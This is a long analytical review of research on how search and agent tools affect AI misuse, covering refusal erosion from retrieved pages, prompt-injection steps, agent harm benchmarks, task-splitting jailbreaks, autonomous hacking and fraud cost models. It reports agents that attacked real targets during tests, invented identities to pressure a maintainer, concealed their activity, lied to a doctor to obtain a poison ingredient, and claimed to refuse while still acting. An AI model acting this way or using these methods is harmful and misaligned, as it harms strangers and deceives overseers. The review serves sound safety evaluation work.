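Harmfulness did not rise steadily as pages became more helpful, although the equation assumes that it does. Pages at level 2 discuss the subject without supplying what the request asks for. The equation predicts an average score of about 2.42 for these pages, but the models scored 2.73. Levels 3 and 4 were almost the same, at 2.71 each. Most of the increase therefore came between pages that openly oppose the request and pages that merely discuss it. The equation is reasonable for comparing the causes, but it predicts the effect of a particular page poorly.

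### Why a warning can weaken a refusal

The strangest result is that pages warning against a behaviour made the models more willing to help with it. The 25% increase that Nawal and colleagues report is a rise in score from 1.80 to 2.25, not a 25% increase in the number of requests answered. A model that refuses everything still scores 1, so the same rise would be 56% if refusal counted as zero. The absolute rise of 0.45 points is easier to interpret. Scores rose for seven of the eight models, and the change was statistically reliable in five.

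In one case, Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, refused to write a bomb threat. It then read a page about how a workplace should respond to a bomb threat, with nothing about how to write one. After reading the page, it wrote the threat and noted that such threats are illegal.

Nawal and colleagues think the page brings up a subject the model already knows about, and the model answers from its own knowledge. They tested this on two Qwen models. When a warning page made answers more harmful, 88 to 90% of their three-word sequences appeared nowhere on the page. These answers also usually shared more words with what the same model wrote without its refusals than with the page.

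They also estimated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a refusal. For the smaller of the two, the probability was 83% without a page and 18% with a warning page. When they kept the warning but replaced the page's words about the harmful subject with neutral ones, it rose to 65%. With an unrelated page of the same length, it was 77%. The measure is rough because it counts opening words such as "I", which can also begin a helpful answer. But the results of a separate test on all eight models were consistent with it. With pages on unrelated subjects, average harmfulness fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page.

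If this explanation is right, blocking dangerous websites will not prevent the problem, because the harmful details come from the model. It also means that a more harmful answer after retrieval is not necessarily better informed. In the bomb threat example, web access made the model comply with the request but gave the user no other benefit.

The evidence on stance is weaker than the evidence on timing because comparing stances requires different pages. A warning may differ from a set of instructions in length, authority and wording as well as stance, whereas the Inline, DEFER and Agent conditions used identical pages.

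### Commercial models and filters

Nawal and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on six commercial models, using warning pages only. Each figure below is a change in average harmfulness on the five-point scale.

| Model | Extra effect of fetching on a harmful request | Effect of a warning page |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.31 | +0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.08 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.37 | +0.22 |
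| GPT-4 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.7 and 3.5 respectively) | +0.26 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.04 | +0.07 |

The warning pages had very little effect on GPT-4, Claude and o4-mini, which refused nearly everything without them. Claude's average without a page was 1.00, the lowest possible score. The last column also leaves out requests for copyrighted text, where warning pages made four of the six models much less compliant, by 1.75 to 3.38 points. Nawal and colleagues reasonably exclude these requests because the pages mostly discussed enforcement instead of the work in question, and reproducing song lyrics poses little danger to the public. But copyright makes up a quarter of the 320 requests, and including it would probably turn the overall effect negative for at least three of the models.

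All six models are old by now, and neither study included the models that most people use in December 2026. The claim that search weakens refusals is therefore only weakly supported for the leading chatbots, though it is well supported for small open-weight models.

None of this can happen unless the model also starts searching. When Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models harmful requests and an optional tool for fetching pages, the smallest Qwen model used the tool for 85% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 27% and o4-mini for 1.4%. A user can partly get around low tool use by supplying a page's address, as in the main experiment.

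A deployed chatbot also has filters. Nawal and colleagues tried several defences on the open-weight models, using Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, for the filtering:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Filtering pages before the model reads them | Flagged 19% of opposing pages and 39% of the most helpful ones |
| Replacing each page with a summary | Cut the rise over Control from 0.92 to 0.58 |
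| Giving the model only the most relevant passages | Left a rise of 0.88 |
| Filtering the answers | Cut attack success from 46.4% to 5.1% with retrieval, and from 24.6% to 3.6% without |
| Judging the request and the page together | Caught 86% of harmful pairs and no harmless ones |

Filtering the answers was by far the most effective defense. Nawal and colleagues stress that after filtering, attack success was still 42% higher with retrieval than without it, but the absolute difference was only 1.5 percentage points, down from nearly 22. However, the filter wrongly flagged 21 to 25% of answers in the Agent condition, compared with 7 to 9% without retrieval, and a company would find that hard to accept in a public chatbot.

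The classifier caught 97% of the harmful requests when it saw the request alone, so judging the request and the page together helped less than it appears to. When the experimenters kept the same pages but replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the page, the classifier flagged only 35% of cases. Some of those pages are harmless to summarise, so the 65% it didn't flag isn't a failure rate, but the drop shows that the classifier relied mostly on the request.

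Providers could adopt the DEFER arrangement as an easy partial remedy, having the model read a page before it sees the user's request. On trivia questions, seven models averaged 85% accuracy this way, compared with 69% when they had to fetch and answer in one go. But DEFER removes only the effect of timing, so harmfulness stays well above its level without retrieval.

### Finding out about a particular person

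Both studies graded how far a model complied with a harmful request, but neither checked whether web access made the harmful answers more useful. For many requests, it may not. Web access matters most when the request depends on facts about one person or organisation, and *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies these cases.

Kim and colleagues' paper, first posted in October 2024, examines cyberattacks that use personal information. It covers, with and without web tools, collecting personal data, writing posts that impersonate someone, and writing phishing emails for a particular target. A chat-only model can write a fluent email, but it has to guess the recipient's job and colleagues unless the user looks them up. A model with search can look these up itself and repeat the process for the next name on the list. The researchers concluded that the safeguards in commercial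 models at the time did little to prevent this misuse. Those models are now about two years old, so the study is better evidence of which tasks benefit from web access than of which requests current chatbots will carry out.

In a more recent study, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested how much help ChatGPT gives with surveillance without looking anyone up. They put 110 requests to the free, logged-out version, with final testing in May 2026. The requests covered subjects such as camera networks, code for monitoring people's messages, and methods for working out where a person lives from their posts. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used jailbreaks. The two sets described different scenarios, so the gap does not measure how well the jailbreaks worked.

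ChatGPT complied most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12 cases) and least often with requests for disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). In a few cases it refused, then supplied code for a narrower version of the request. Some requests, such as planning number-plate cameras for a city, were close to ordinary engineering work, so answering them is weaker evidence of a failed safeguard than answering a request about hidden microphones in a flat. One person labelled the answers, and two language models agreed with those labels between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions.

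Hussain and Vincent did not compare answers with search on and off. Most of what they describe is general method and software, which a model can produce from what it learned in training. Someone planning a monitoring system may therefore get much of the design from a chat-only model. Someone tracking one activist needs that activist's recent posts, and has to find them without the model's help if it can't search the web. They argue that the chatbot helps by gathering scattered information and adapting it to the user's situation, and they leave a comparison with ordinary web search to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, the 60% rate for plain requests mainly shows how willing ChatGPT was to comply in spring 2026 and provides little evidence of how much it helped.

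### Instructions from strangers

In all of these cases the person at the keyboard wants the harm. Indirect prompt injection reverses this. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, set out the threats it creates for services built on language models. In general terms, an attack works like this:

1. The attacker writes instructions into something they control and a chatbot may read, such as a web page, a review or an email. The text may be invisible to human visitors.
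2. A user asks the chatbot an innocent question, and the chatbot fetches the page in order to answer it.
3. The page's text reaches the model through the same channel as the user's question, so the model may follow the attacker's instructions.
4. The model then does something for the attacker while it appears to be helping the user.

At the last step, the model's options depend on its tools. A chatbot that can only search and reply can still recommend a fraudulent website as trustworthy or ask the user for a password. Greshake and colleagues point out that people may trust a search engine's answer more than a phishing email. If the chatbot can also read the user's messages and send new ones, it may be able to pass private information to the attacker without the user doing anything. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is meant to reduce this danger, which is greater for agents that act on websites.

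The victim is often the user because the user has what the attacker wants, such as the contents of an inbox. The attacker cannot open the inbox directly but may be able to reach it through the user's chatbot, which acts with the user's permissions. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares the effects of such attacks to those of cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone plants code on a website and a visitor's browser runs it with the visitor's permissions.

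A user can also write instructions on a web page and send a chatbot to read them. The user is then the attacker, and the page is another way to deliver a jailbreak. An evaluator should count this as a jailbreak, since the remedy is to deal with the user's account.

Measured success rates for these attacks vary with how hard the attacker tries. Nasr and colleagues' tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences they tested. An ordinary user's risk is far lower, because it also depends on how often the chatbot reads a page with hidden instructions. If one page in 10,000 had them and the model obeyed 90% of the time, about one page in 11,000 would lead to a successful attack. Someone who asks a few questions a day would face little risk at that rate, but a company whose agents read a million pages a month could expect about 90 successful attacks a month.

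The attacker's effort hardly grows with the number of victims, because one page can reach every chatbot that reads it. The attacker also doesn't need an account with the provider or a jailbreak of their own. Web access therefore gives criminals a way to reach many people, which a chat-only model doesn't, but a test that compares a malicious user's results with search on and off would miss this.

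## Testing the model with code execution and the power to act

A chatbot that can only search and reply relies on the user to send the email or run the program. A chatbot that can also run code and operate a browser can do these things itself and see the results. For example, if someone wants to extract the names from a thousand staff directories, a chatbot without a code tool can write the program, but the user has to run it and paste any error message back into the chat. With a code tool, the chatbot can run the program, read the error and try again.

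Retrying matters most in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete all of them only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If it notices every failure and gets a second try with the same chance of success, it will finish about 95% of the time. Real failures are less independent than that, because a model that misreads a page once will probably misread it again. Still, an agent can work unattended and finish jobs that few people would have the patience to guide step by step in a chat window.

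### Degrees of access

"Code execution" and "computer use" can mean quite different things:

| Arrangement | What the model can do | What it can harm directly |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed code sandbox | Run and correct programs, and work on files the user supplies | Nothing outside the sandbox, until the user takes the result away |
| Sandbox with network access | The same, and also download tools, contact other machines and open accounts | Any service or person it can reach |
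| Browser logged in to real accounts | Post, send messages and buy things in the account holder's name | The account holder, and anybody the account can reach |

ChatGPT's original code interpreter ran in a sealed sandbox. A logged-in browser can do damage without running any code, because websites treat its clicks as the user's own. Evaluators should record which setup they tested, whether a person had to approve the agent's actions, and how many steps the agent could take. Step limits in the studies below range from 10 to 40, and an agent with a low limit may look harmless only because it ran out of steps.

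### Whether refusals carry over from chat

Two sets of tests from 2024 examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses to carry it out as an agent. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. Variations with less detail, or with a hint about which tool to use first, bring the total to 440. Each task needs two to eight tools, such as a search engine and an email program. The tools are simulated, so a search returns prepared text and no email reaches anyone.

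The harm score gives partial credit for the steps an agent completes, so a score of 50% doesn't mean it finished half the tasks. The last column of the table covers harmless versions of the same tasks, leaving out the few the model refused.

| Model | Refused, no jailbreak | Harm score, no jailbreak | Harm score, with a jailbreak | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
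| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 72.7% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 68.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 7.4% | 23.3% | 39.7% |

The jailbreak was a single template, designed for chatbots and slightly adapted. When it worked, the agents did the harmful tasks about as well as the harmless ones.

To compare agents with chat, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote similar requests that a model could answer in words. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these but only 50.0% of the agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% in chat and 88.6% as an agent. The paper gives the number of tasks as 76, but the percentages fit a set of 44, in which case Claude 3.5 Sonnet's seven-point difference comes from three requests. Under the jailbreak, the differences were mostly larger, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% in chat and 29.5% as an agent. The older Claude 3 Haiku instead refused more often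 as an agent.

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found a much wider gap on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviours. In 47 of them, the agent has to write something harmful and send or post it. The other 53 are harmful actions on a website, such as repeatedly guessing somebody's password. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and attempted 74% as a browser agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed least, attempting only 11% and 10% as agents. After some of the researchers reworded the requests that the agents had refused, GPT-4o attempted 98%.

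These percentages count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a grader judged whether the agent was trying to do what the user wanted. The chat and browser requests also differed in content. "Write a blackmail letter" became an instruction to write one and send it to a particular address, and a chat-only model can't carry out a request to guess passwords. Some of the 62-point gap for GPT-4o may therefore come from the changed requests.

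Kumar and colleagues also looked for the cause. Giving the models dummy tools, without the rest of the agent software, left their refusals about as strong as in chat. Putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the request had the same result, except with Gemini. The Wikipedia result agrees with Nawal and colleagues' finding that pages on unrelated subjects don't weaken refusals. Kumar and colleagues suggest that safety training had covered tools, but not the combination of tools, long inputs and a history of actions that an agent works with. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation.

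Coding agents show a similar weakness. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a study in which placing a model inside a code agent raised attack success by a factor of 1.6 on average. Up to a third of the malicious programs ran without changes. There is therefore good evidence that attacks on models of that period succeeded more often when the models acted as agents than when they only chatted, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the model and on how closely the chat requests match the agent tasks.

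### Finishing the task

*SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents completed the harmful tasks they started. Yu and colleagues used the same 250 harmful tasks in their retrieval experiment, but in *SAFEARENA* agents carry them out on working copies of a forum, a shop, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. Each harmful task is paired with a harmless one that needs the same skills. In one pair, the agent fills in a shop's contact form with either a blackmail threat or a thank-you note.

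An automatic check of the websites found that GPT-4o had completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks and 34.4% of the harmless ones. The open-weight Qwen-2-VL-72B completed 26.0% of the harmful tasks. A model that read the records of the runs gave higher rates, 34.7% for GPT-4o and 27.3% for Qwen. Human reviewers put Qwen at 22.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 6.2%.

The better-known figure for GPT-4o is 34.7%, which Tur and colleagues describe as a share of 250 tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 250 gives that percentage, but 52 out of 150 does. People wrote 150 of the tasks without a model's help, so the model judge probably graded only those. The 22.8% from the automatic check is the more reliable figure for the full set, although the check can miss harm in an unexpected form, such as an abusive message posted on the wrong page.

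By the reviewers' count, Claude refused 18.8% of the tasks immediately and another 45.1% after it had begun. Checking only its first reply would therefore have missed most of its refusals, and checking only the last would have missed any harmful actions it took before stopping.

A person then tried to get Claude to complete 49 tasks it had refused, by splitting each into innocent-looking steps and giving them one at a time. Claude completed all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts. In chat, a user who splits a task can put the pieces together privately. An agent carries out the pieces on the same website in one session, so a classifier applied to the whole session at least has a chance of detecting the overall task.

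Tur and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers poorly to web tasks. They found that agents often complied, but they didn't put the same requests to the models in chat, so their results cannot show how much of that compliance would also have happened there.

### Newer models on a real phone

The most informative recent test uses live services. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected models to a physical phone with ordinary commercial apps and gave them 50 harmful tasks in plain language, without a jailbreak.

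| Model | Completed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 96% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 78% | 0% |

A reviewer approved every action and stopped the last harmful one, such as the tap that would have posted an insult, so a task counted as "completed" if the agent tried to take the final step. For repetitive tasks such as mass reporting, two relevant actions were enough. Gemini averaged more than five minutes and 21 cents per task across all the tasks, while a person doing the phone tasks by hand needed 78 seconds. Gemini therefore saves a malicious user effort but not time, although GUI-Owl took only 58 seconds.

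Sun and colleagues defined misuse by six laws and regulations on the use of apps. Nearly 12% of the original cases concern social antagonism, which includes arguing against marriage and flaunting wealth. Many companies would allow that, so compliance doesn't always mean a safeguard failed. But the tasks also included fraud, and in a larger test that recorded only the first step, Gemini refused just 1.4% of the fraud requests. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, persuaded a real online doctor to write a prescription, and placed and paid for a real order for an ingredient of a highly toxic substance. A single run can't show how often this would happen.

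The agents sometimes failed to refuse instructions that they could recognise as harmful. When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl to judge the instructions, it identified 68.8% as harmful, but it refused none of them when acting as an agent.

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini suggests that giving a model tools need not lead to weak refusals. Anthropic's models also refuse most malicious tasks in controlled tests. Without additional safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of malicious computer-use tasks, according to the developer blog post *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refuses malicious requests in Anthropic's coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did. It also refuses more legitimate requests, so part of the improvement may come from general caution.

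### When a low score is misleading

An agent can get a low harm score because it refuses harmful tasks or because it does them badly. In AgentHarm, Gemini 1.0 Pro refused less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a lower harm score, 7.4% against 13.5%. Its score on harmless versions of the tasks was less than half of Claude's. The lower harm score doesn't show that Gemini was the safer agent, since a small improvement in its ability to use tools could have made it more harmful.

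Tur and colleagues try to correct for this with a normalised safety score, which uses only the pairs whose harmless task the agent completed:

safety score = 1 − (pairs in which it completed both tasks) / (harmless tasks it completed)

An agent that completes 100 harmless tasks and 45 of their harmful twins scores 55%, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result. The correction is incomplete, because an agent that never refused but finished any given task only half the time, at random, would score 50%. Such random failures may be why Llama 3.2 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (34.0% against 31.7%) although it refused about a third as often. Repeating each task several times would help distinguish agents that consistently refuse from unreliable ones, which will sometimes finish the harmful task.

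The problem persists in current models. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office tasks that become harmful only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, the agent books a hot tub session for a client whose record says that she is pregnant and should avoid hot water. Nobody asks for harm in these tasks, so the results don't measure jailbreaking. GPT-6.1 Sol had its lowest harm rate, 0.2%, at a high-effort setting, but there it looped until it ran out of steps in 93% of runs. At low effort, it finished 83.6% of the matching harmless tasks, so somebody might actually use it, but it caused harm in 3.6% of runs.

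An agent's messages can also misrepresent what it did. In one run in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the agent submitted spam and then wrote that it could not help with that. Kumar and colleagues saw agents apologise and decline, then carry on clicking. A grader that searches the final message for a refusal would count such runs as safe. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by scoring harm from the website's log of what the agent confirmed.

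Tests on simulated websites can overstate or understate what an agent could do on real ones. Kumar and colleagues used 40 synthetic sites for 77 of their 100 behaviours, with only the functions each task needed. A real site has more menus in which an agent can get lost, and it may have staff who close suspicious accounts. A simulation may also not register a method its designers didn't expect. Sun and colleagues compared their phone results with a test in which the agent had to follow one recorded path. Of 250 runs, 113 succeeded on the phone but failed the recorded version without a refusal, usually because the agent had found another way to do the same thing.

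### Agents and software flaws

Hacking is a good test of the power to act, because a program either breaks into a system or doesn't. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) tested agents on 15 flaws in isolated websites and counted a success if one of five attempts worked within ten minutes. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) then used 15 publicly known flaws in real software, reproduced in a sandbox. GPT-4 succeeded on 40% of individual attempts, at an average cost of $3.52 each, or $8.80 per success. Within five attempts it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%), close to the 92% expected from five independent attempts at a 40% success rate. Without a description of the flaw, it exploited only one (7%). The other nine models exploited none.

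GPT-4 could therefore use a known weakness but could rarely find and exploit one by itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which teams of agents overcame that limit and exploited flaws that nobody had published. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of a whole attack. Attackers now also use agents in real intrusions. The 2024 success rates are far too low for today's models, and the 2024 prices are out of date too.

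### The evaluations disclosed in August 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against outside people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

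In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent people harmful files, and one left instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that helped later agents reuse its accounts. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

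No user asked for this. The agents were trying to finish the exercise AISI had set, so the incident is evidence of what connected models can do, not of jailbreaking. It shows that a model with network access can carry out a long deception of strangers without a person directing each step, and someone who wanted to deceive people could use that ability.

Agents went outside the test in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from that one run. These numbers don't give a rate for ordinary use. The runs weren't independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it couldn't solve the exercise by the intended route. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because some agents went outside the test even with correct instructions.

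OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. He is right that the set-up made trouble likely, but AISI had relied on the models' training to make explicit prohibitions unnecessary, and that training was still in place when the agent invented people to pressure a volunteer.

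In a second case, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told the agents in a hacking exercise that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target shared its name with a real website. An OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, then found and used its login details. Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case a week earlier, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Evaluators should check from inside the sandbox that it has no internet connection before they give an agent a target.

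### Safeguards switched off for the test

AISI disabled the classifiers to measure the most that the models could do. That is sensible before release, but a malicious customer would have to get past the classifiers first. The same caution applies to some older tests; Kumar and colleagues, for example, turned off Gemini's safety filter.

An evaluator with the developer's cooperation can run the same tasks twice, once with the classifiers on and once with them off. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks with the classifiers off and 5 with them on. The first result measures what the agent could do for somebody who defeated the classifiers completely, and the second measures what it would do for somebody who just asked. Which result matters more depends on how hard the classifiers are to defeat when the model is working as an agent.

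## Working out whether connection multiplies misuse

Tests of connected models measure how often agents refuse, how often they finish a task and what a run costs. An evaluator has to combine those figures to find out whether search and tools let one person do more harm. Misuse scales when each person completes more harmful acts, such as frauds that bring in money, per day or per dollar. Harmful answers that nobody acts on don't count.

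### The model

The number of results one person can expect is

expected results = attempts × chance of passing the safeguards × chance the output is usable × chance the task is completed × chance of not being stopped

Passing the safeguards means getting past refusal training and filters. An attempt that passes them can still be stopped later if the provider interrupts the task or closes the account, or if an outside service such as a bank blocks it. Each attempt costs the model fees plus the value of the person's time. Dividing that cost by the product of the four chances gives the cost per result.

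Each chance applies only to attempts that got through the earlier steps, so an evaluator who takes figures from published tests can easily count the same failure twice. For example, the completion rates in *SAFEARENA* already count refused tasks as failures, so multiplying them by the chance of passing the safeguards would count those refusals again.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied a similar model to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, both with and without AI, then multiplied these factors to get the expected damage. The AI systems of the time raised the expected damage for seven of the nine. No single factor accounted for most of the increase.

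They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts estimated only one case, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. This is a problem because giving a model tools probably changes the number of attempts most. The one-person model also leaves out the number of attackers, which tools could increase by letting less skilled people try.

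### An example with invented numbers

Suppose somebody wants to commit the same small fraud over and over. They can use a chat-only model and carry out each step by hand, or use a hosted agent that carries out most of the steps. The inputs below are imaginary, and for simplicity only the provider stops attempts.

| | Chat only | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per attempt, at $30 an hour | 1 hour ($30) | 2 minutes ($1) |
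| Model fees per attempt | $0.10 | $2 |
| Chance of passing the safeguards | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance the output is usable | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance the task is completed | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of not being stopped | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All four chances multiplied | 0.324 | 0.09 |
| Attempts in eight hours | 8 | 240 |
| Results in eight hours | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| Cost per result | $93 | $33 |

The unattended agent finishes half as often as the person does, and the provider stops five times as large a share of its attempts. Together these cut an attempt's chance of success by a factor of 3.6, but each attempt costs a tenth as much, so connection still produces more results for the same money. Over a day, the person gets about eight times as many results with the agent as without it.

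That advantage shrinks if each successful fraud also needs human work. If moving the money takes another half hour, for example, the connected fraudster completes about nine frauds in eight hours and the chat-only one about two. The example also assumes that 240 suitable victims are available each day.

The table omits the cost of finding a jailbreak because the attacker pays it only once. A jailbreak that costs $3,000 to find adds $30 per result over the first 100 results on either route, so an expensive jailbreak deters people who want a few results much more than people who want thousands. The connected fraudster reaches 100 results in five working days, while the chat-only one takes 39.

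### How much the provider has to catch

With everything else unchanged, the connected route becomes the more expensive one once the provider stops more than about 82% of attempts. The calculation sets the two costs per result equal:

3 / (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.3 × *q*) = 92.90

Here *q*, the chance of not being stopped, is about 0.18. A fraudster who cares more about volume than money would tolerate more blocking before giving up the connected route, since it still gives more results per day until the provider stops 94% of attempts.

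An 82% catch rate may be more achievable than it sounds, because the provider of a hosted agent can see every step of its work. The provider of a chat-only model sees a request for a letter but not what the user does with it, while the provider of an agent can also see the search for victims, the list of addresses and the sending. If a task has 20 steps and the monitor has an independent chance of a little over 8% of catching each one, it will catch 82% of tasks. Real monitors would do worse, since one that misses a fraud at the third step may well miss it at the fourth. An alert at the last step may also come after the email has been sent.

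An attacker who is stopped can also lose the account. If replacing it takes $10 of time or money, the cost per result rises from $33 to $89 on the connected route, but only from $93 to $96 on the chat-only route. At a little over $11 per account, the connected route is no longer cheaper. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the replacement time directly. One team of testers looks for jailbreaks without losing its accounts, a second team finds out how long it takes to get round identity checks after a ban, and the developer adds the two times together.

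The chance of being stopped thus decides the comparison, and outsiders have less evidence about it than about any other input. Published success rates for jailbreaks and agent tasks mostly come from tests in which no provider was trying to stop the attack.

### Harms that multiply and harms that don't

Fraud, phishing and intrusion fit the model well. Each attempt costs little, a failed one does the attacker little harm, and the attacker can do nearly all the work through a computer. As early as GPT-3.5, *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of generating a phishing email tailored to one person at under a cent. The labour of finding and researching victims was then a much larger expense, and a chatbot with web access can do part of it.

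A lower cost per result also makes it profitable to target victims who weren't worth targeting before. In the example, a victim worth $50 is unprofitable for the chat-only fraudster, whose cost per result is $93, but profitable for the connected fraudster, whose cost is $33. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) makes this argument about extortion, where gangs had concentrated on large organisations because each attack needed skilled staff. Its prototype ran an attack from start to finish for about 70 cents in model fees. A real attacker would have other costs, though, and, unlike the prototype, would have to collect a ransom.

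*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) also treats whether the profit exceeds the cost as the open question. It judged its own attacks probably still too expensive to be profitable, but noted that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Falling prices reduce the cost of the connected route but barely change the cost of the chat-only one. In the example, fees are two thirds of the cost of a connected attempt and a third of one percent of the cost of a chat-only attempt. If fees fell to zero, a connected result would cost $11 and a chat-only result would still cost $93.

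The model fits biological and chemical weapons poorly, because materials and physical skill limit the number of attempts. If a project needs 200 hours of buying, practising and laboratory work, and ten hours of reading, an agent that cuts the reading to ten minutes saves less than 5% of the total time. But an agent can ease the limit somewhat by helping with the buying, as the one that obtained a prescription for a poison ingredient did.

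With harms like these, a single success could be a catastrophe, so results per day is also the wrong measure. Clymer and colleagues instead estimate how many people would persist long enough to succeed. Their model starts with a curve showing a novice's chance of success over time without the chatbot, and an estimate of how many novices would spend a given amount of time trying. The developer redraws the curve for someone using the chatbot with no safeguards, then shifts it later by the time it takes to get past the safeguards. The added risk is the risk with the safeguarded chatbot minus the risk without the chatbot. They count an effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks and is made by someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. In such a model, web access matters if it saves weeks of work, but saving an afternoon makes little difference.

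### Downloaded models with the same tools

If a criminal instead connects an open-weight model to a browser and a code tool, the provider can't see the agent's work. The criminal doesn't even need to be the one who removes the model's refusal training. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that this training had already been removed.

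In the worked example, such a criminal could use a downloaded model little more than a third as good at the work as the hosted agent and pay the same per result. With a downloaded model, the chances of passing the safeguards and of not being stopped both rise to 1. At the same $3 per attempt, it then matches the hosted agent's cost of $33 per result if 9% of its attempts produce usable output and finish the task. The hosted agent does this in 24% of the attempts that get past its safeguards and that nobody stops.

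In practice the margin is narrower. Banks, email services and the victims' own defences stop some attempts whatever model the criminal uses. The strongest open-weight models are also too big to run on an ordinary computer, so many users would rent them from a cloud company, which can keep logs. But a modest model on a single server could handle simple frauds, so hosted safeguards do less to prevent those.

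Whether a downloaded model is good enough depends on how far it trails the hosted ones. In August 2025 the gap looked reassuring. OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible, using web browsing for biology and coding tools for hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the model still fell short of o3, a closed model the company already offered.

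Open-weight models are now only a few months behind public closed models on most measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model and looked up when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI measures an average gap of four months since January on its own index. Developers may have better models that they haven't released, as Raschka notes, but criminals can't rent those.

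In hacking, open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

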